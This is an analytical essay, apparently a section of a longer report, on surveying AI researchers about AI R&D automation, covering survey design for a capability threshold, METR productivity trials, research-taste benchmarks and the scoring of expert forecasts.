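Asking separately about today and 30 April separates judgements of the present model from forecasts. It also lets the company spot contradictory answers. Specifying two engineers replaces "modest", which one person might take to mean a weekend's work and another a company-wide project. Two is arbitrary, and the company should choose a number that matches its actual plans.

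The question includes conditions about quality and supervision because Anthropic found that some respondents had been forecasting an easier or different threshold. Some people may still misunderstand, so everyone describes the work they had in mind. If an answer is unclear, the company should send the same written clarification to every respondent and publish the results from before and after it was sent. If someone still doesn't answer, the results should show a missing answer.

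The survey's title can be "Survey on Claude Opus 4.6". The introduction can say that the answers will help decide which safeguards the model needs, without naming a level or mentioning what the company expects. Someone outside the release team should collect the answers and remove respondents' names.

Respondents should come from every research team, and each should spend at least a couple of hours with the model first, as respondents did for Opus 4. Reporting heavy and light users separately would show whether they disagree and make it easier to compare the results with the next survey. The company should also decide beforehand what it will do with the answers. For instance, it might treat the threshold as possibly crossed if the average answer to (b) is above 5%.

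Even this version would miss the company that METR described, where people only choose the direction of research and AI does the rest. To cover it, the survey would need another question, such as how likely the company's AI progress would be to go at least twice as fast with the model as without any AI. Researchers have less evidence for answering this, because they see their own team's work and not the pace of the whole company.

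## Comparing the answers with measurements and later events

A researcher who predicts that AI will do half of her work by 2031 is judging both how much AI does for her today and how fast that will change. She could be right about one and wrong about the other, so an interviewer has to check them separately. An experiment or a log of working time can test the first judgement within weeks. Nobody can settle the second before 2031, although some of the tasks that respondents mention may be automated much sooner.

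### Whether people can tell how much AI helps them now

METR tested the first kind of judgement in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Davison describes the design in *Does AI really make coding faster?*. Sixteen experienced developers, who had worked on large open-source projects for several years, listed real tasks they would normally have done. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on, so the developers could not save it for the easy ones. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

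Before the trial, the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had sped them up by 20%. That belief differs from the measured slowdown by 39 percentage points, which people often quote as a 40-point error. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size was quite uncertain. Even if the true slowdown was 2%, the developers' estimate was off by 22 points and in the wrong direction.

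In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, involving 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call its results an unreliable signal. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both intervals include no effect (38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and 15% less to 9% more for the new ones).

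The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed it. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

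Held-back tasks can make the measured saving much smaller than the real one. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 9 hours each and two take 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured total falls from 80 hours to 72, a saving of only 10%. Because of this effect, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it describes its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

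METR's proposed remedies include giving everyone the same task, so that people can't choose their own. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

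So nobody has a trustworthy measurement of how much the tools of December 2026 speed up a researcher compared with no AI. The slowdown of early 2025 can't be applied to them, because the tools have changed too much. People may well still misjudge their own speed, but the size of the error could be different now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI. A fourfold gain means a time saving of 75%. Subtracting the earlier error of 40 points would leave a saving of 35%, or a gain of about 1.5 times, but nothing shows that the same error applies. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat below fourfold.

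Another approach is to measure a whole company's output. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) says that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

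### What has happened to the 2024 forecasts

The five-year period that Owen's eight participants discussed ends no later than August 2029. The participants gave no probabilities, so a check before then can only compare their descriptions with what AI does now. Most of the evidence for that comparison comes from leading AI companies, where only a minority of the eight worked.

The two most optimistic participants expected researchers to describe an experiment in ordinary language and have an agent write the code and run it. That is now routine at the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every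 day that the research staff worked. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Owen estimated that such an agent could automate half or more of these two participants' work. Anthropic's own ratings for August indicate that AI did most of a task from a general request in only about a quarter of the company's research and development. An agent roughly like the predicted one has arrived about three years early, but those ratings do not yet show the predicted effect on the working week.

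Debugging has changed a lot too. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken two or three days. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Participants in 2024 stressed that some bugs are far worse than others, and this still seems to be true.

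The evidence on monitoring training runs is weaker. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's task list, and found a notable increase in monitoring between January and August. But the amount of text agents produce while monitoring a run doesn't show how many hours of monitoring they have saved people.

For analysing results, the most informative test used unpublished papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. They gave each question to an agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

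The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas were wrong, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance either, even after dozens of rounds. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but companies have since released stronger models.

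All eight participants expected automation to centre on coding and debugging first and to reach hypotheses and analysis later, and so far they have been right. The four in the middle group, who expected better assistants but little full automation, look too cautious about implementation. The two pessimists are harder to judge. One thought AI assistance would raise output by at most 20 to 50%. If METR's central estimates are right, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 70% faster (80% of a total speedup of 90%), which would already exceed that limit. At the low end of METR's range, the pessimist would still be right.

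### Choosing what to work on

Six of the eight had also stressed the importance of planning. OpenAI found that high-level planning is still a minimal share of what its agents write. This is limited evidence that agents do little planning, because planning takes few words, and the share would be small even if they did a lot of it. Owen's participants likewise spent little dedicated time on planning. OpenAI also says explicitly that people still set its research priorities.

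Several groups have tried to test this ability, often called research taste, directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced safety researchers score research proposals that an AI model had written. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal from these pairs 77% of the time. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

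With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The comparison also somewhat favors the researchers, because they could talk to colleagues and the models could not. Before those discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. One reader commenting on *TASTE* complained of too few resources for a considered opinion. The more basic problem is that models score higher by agreeing with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

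*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided that last problem by scoring results, and found that the best model beat the experts. Each of its eight tasks is a fixed research problem, such as choosing data for training a model. The person or model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes all the code. A model that matches the expert's score in half the computing time counts as having twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 times the experts' taste, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, when compared with the best of at least two experts on each task.

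Unlike the researchers in *TASTE*, nobody in *TasteVal* had to decide whether a problem was worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check. The two results are therefore compatible if AI is good at working out how to reach a goal that someone else has set but poor at choosing the goal. This would also explain why the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly, since the questions had no score to improve.

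Other evidence is divided in roughly the same way. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had led a working session astray, and had Claude judge whether an AI model would have chosen a better next step. Claude judged that Anthropic's best model of November 2025 did better in 51% of cases, and its best model of April 2026 in 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, this shows that the models improved, not that they choose better than people. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models averaged about 51% on choices between research directions, close to chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals, written from papers available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same topics but rarely found the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind the real papers on expected success,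 and proposals with no human counterpart fared worst.

How fast AI research taste is improving depends on the measure. In *TasteVal*, the computing time that the best models save relative to experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. An interviewer who offers research taste as a task that might change a researcher's mind should therefore say which part of it the AI must do and who will judge the result.

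### How accurate recent forecasts have been

Researchers' five-year forecasts can't be checked yet, but some forecasts for earlier dates can. Epoch AI scored the forecasts about 2025 that 421 people made in the AI Digest survey. Respondents had heard of the survey mainly through the social network X and a newsletter, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

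| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts of benchmark scores were good overall, with one large miss on Cybench. The group did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. It expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. It also expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Automation of someone's daily work is also an effect outside the benchmarks, so the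 group's success with test scores may not carry over to the five-year question.

People who expected such machines by 2030 predicted higher test scores than people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the later-date group's small advantage was not statistically significant. An interviewer therefore can't use one year of test scores to decide which group to believe about 2031. Someone may expect a late date because they think AI will improve slowly, or because they think high scores mean little for real work. A year of rising scores is evidence against only the first reason.

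Specialists' forecasts were less accurate for one coding test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth round of its expert panel, in November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of the forecast. The set had only 15 problems, each worth almost 7 percentage points, so luck could have played a part. Even so, the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. Forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

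In the eighth round, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

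### Whether experts changed their minds

In the same round, the institute repeated a question it had asked in the first round, nine months earlier, about how much AI would matter by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale where 7 is the most important technology of a decade, 8 that of a century, such as electricity, and 9 that of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

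Some panelists changed their answers by more than these averages. About 15% of the 264 raised their answer by more than a level, 11% lowered it by more than a level, and the other 74% stayed within one level. People who expected fast progress and then saw it had no reason to change their answers, so a small average change isn't evidence of stubbornness. To tell whether the panelists changed their answers too little, we would need to know what they had expected to see and how much each surprise should have mattered to them.

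The round's dates for artificial general intelligence are harder to use as evidence of change, as the institute gives no earlier answers to compare them with. They are also easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and named 2050 as the middle date if that happens. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional answers put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so the overall date for even odds is about 2057 or 2058. (This treats the medians as one person's answers, which is only roughly right.)

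METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised many specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that it led many people to expect faster progress and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher whose formula appears above, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who now has to revise their expectations a lot made a mistake earlier. That is too harsh as a general rule, because even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised, but it would be a fair criticism of someone who is always surprised in the same direction.

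An interviewer who has recorded conditional forecasts can measure this for each person. The invented colleague from the earlier interview gave a 20% chance of automation, and said he would give 50% if AI learned to find the cause of a surprising result. If AI does this and he moves to 35%, he has made half the change he predicted. The interviewer can then ask why he didn't move further.

### Scoring the forecasts

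The interviewer has to prepare for scoring during the first interview by recording the exact question, the date of each interview, the task list, and any facts she showed the respondent. She needs a record of the facts because they can change while a survey is running. Several weeks after the AI Digest survey opened, its organisers updated the benchmark scores they gave respondents, and some people had already reasoned from the old ones. The revenue question used an OpenAI figure that was already four months old. A question on the risk of AI persuading people became impossible to score when OpenAI dropped that category from its safety framework. The interviewer should decide in advance what to do if a company renames a product, a test disappears, or a respondent's job no longer exists.

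The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared distance between each forecast and what happened:

(1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability in each forecast, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Three questions in the AI Digest survey were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar threats, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three levels rose. The squared distances between forecast and outcome are 0.4² = 0.16, 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.35² ≈ 0.12, and their average is about 0.26. A person who gave these answers would have done slightly worse than one who said 50% every time, even though two of the three were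 on the right side of 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, but they show how much one confident mistake can raise the average.

The Brier score also gives people a reason to be honest. If a researcher believes the chance is 60% and says so, she can expect a score of 0.24. If she says 90% to sound decisive, she can expect a worse score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

Scoring forecasters on a single question about 2031 works poorly, however many people answer it. Whether AI takes over each researcher's work depends largely on the same general progress, so most respondents will probably get the same outcome. If AI advances quickly, whoever gave the highest probabilities will look like the best forecaster because of one event. Scoring the earlier forecasts too, such as whether AI does each view-changing task by December 2028, gives more results, and the first ones arrive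 much sooner. Respondents who did well on those forecasts deserve somewhat more trust about 2031, though being good at predicting single tasks may not make them good at predicting what share of a whole week's work AI will do.

### Logging time and asking the same people again

Settling the main question requires a record of how the researcher divided her hours in 2026 and what became of those tasks by 2031. METR's trial gives reason not to rely on her memory. She could keep a diary, but the developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report their time. Her phone could instead prompt her at random moments to record what has her attention. Eight prompts a day for ten working days produce 80 answers, and a task that takes 30% of her time will then account for between about 20% and 40% of them. That is accurate enough to separate the big tasks from the small ones. A month of prompts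 would cut the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to about 7.

The prompts should distinguish between doing a task, instructing an AI and checking its work, because the wording proposed earlier limits how long instructing and checking can take. Repeating the log every year would show whether the time spent checking falls as AI improves, which is hard to notice from week to week.

When the interviewer returns, she should ask the original question, word for word, before showing respondents their earlier answers. Otherwise people may repeat their old number to seem consistent. She can then show them the earlier answer and ask what changed. She should also try hard to reach people who have left the field, as some may have left because AI took over their work. If she interviews only those who remain, she will find less automation than there was.

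### Revising the tasks without moving the standard

A returning respondent may say that the task they named no longer matters, and this can be an honest discovery. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main limits on progress, so we should expect the important tasks to change. Suppose the colleague's group now has agents do every search for the cause of a surprising result. His log shows that he used to spend eight hours a week on these searches, and now spends six of those hours deciding which results are worth investigating. Other people can use the log to check what he has learned about his job since 2026.

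It would be different if he said, after the agents passed the agreed test, that a "real" search must include choosing the question. He agreed in 2026 to a test that left this out, and nothing in his work has shown that it was the wrong test. The interviewer should then record the task as done and his forecast as unchanged.

Optimists can also change the standard, by dropping a task that AI still can't do. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. In *Automating AI Research*, he accepts that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that it may not need to, because most progress, in his account, comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Two of Owen's participants had named novelty as an obstacle. If one of them now adopted Clark's argument and raised their forecast,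 the interviewer should ask what had persuaded them. A study of which past advances depended on new ideas would be a good reason, but AI's continued weakness at new ideas would not, since they had said that would keep their forecast low.

In either case, the respondent should name a replacement task before anyone knows whether AI can do it, with an equally exact test and new conditional forecasts. The interviewer keeps the old task in the results and scores it as originally worded. Readers can then see if a respondent replaces their task at every interview, each time just after AI has done the previous one.
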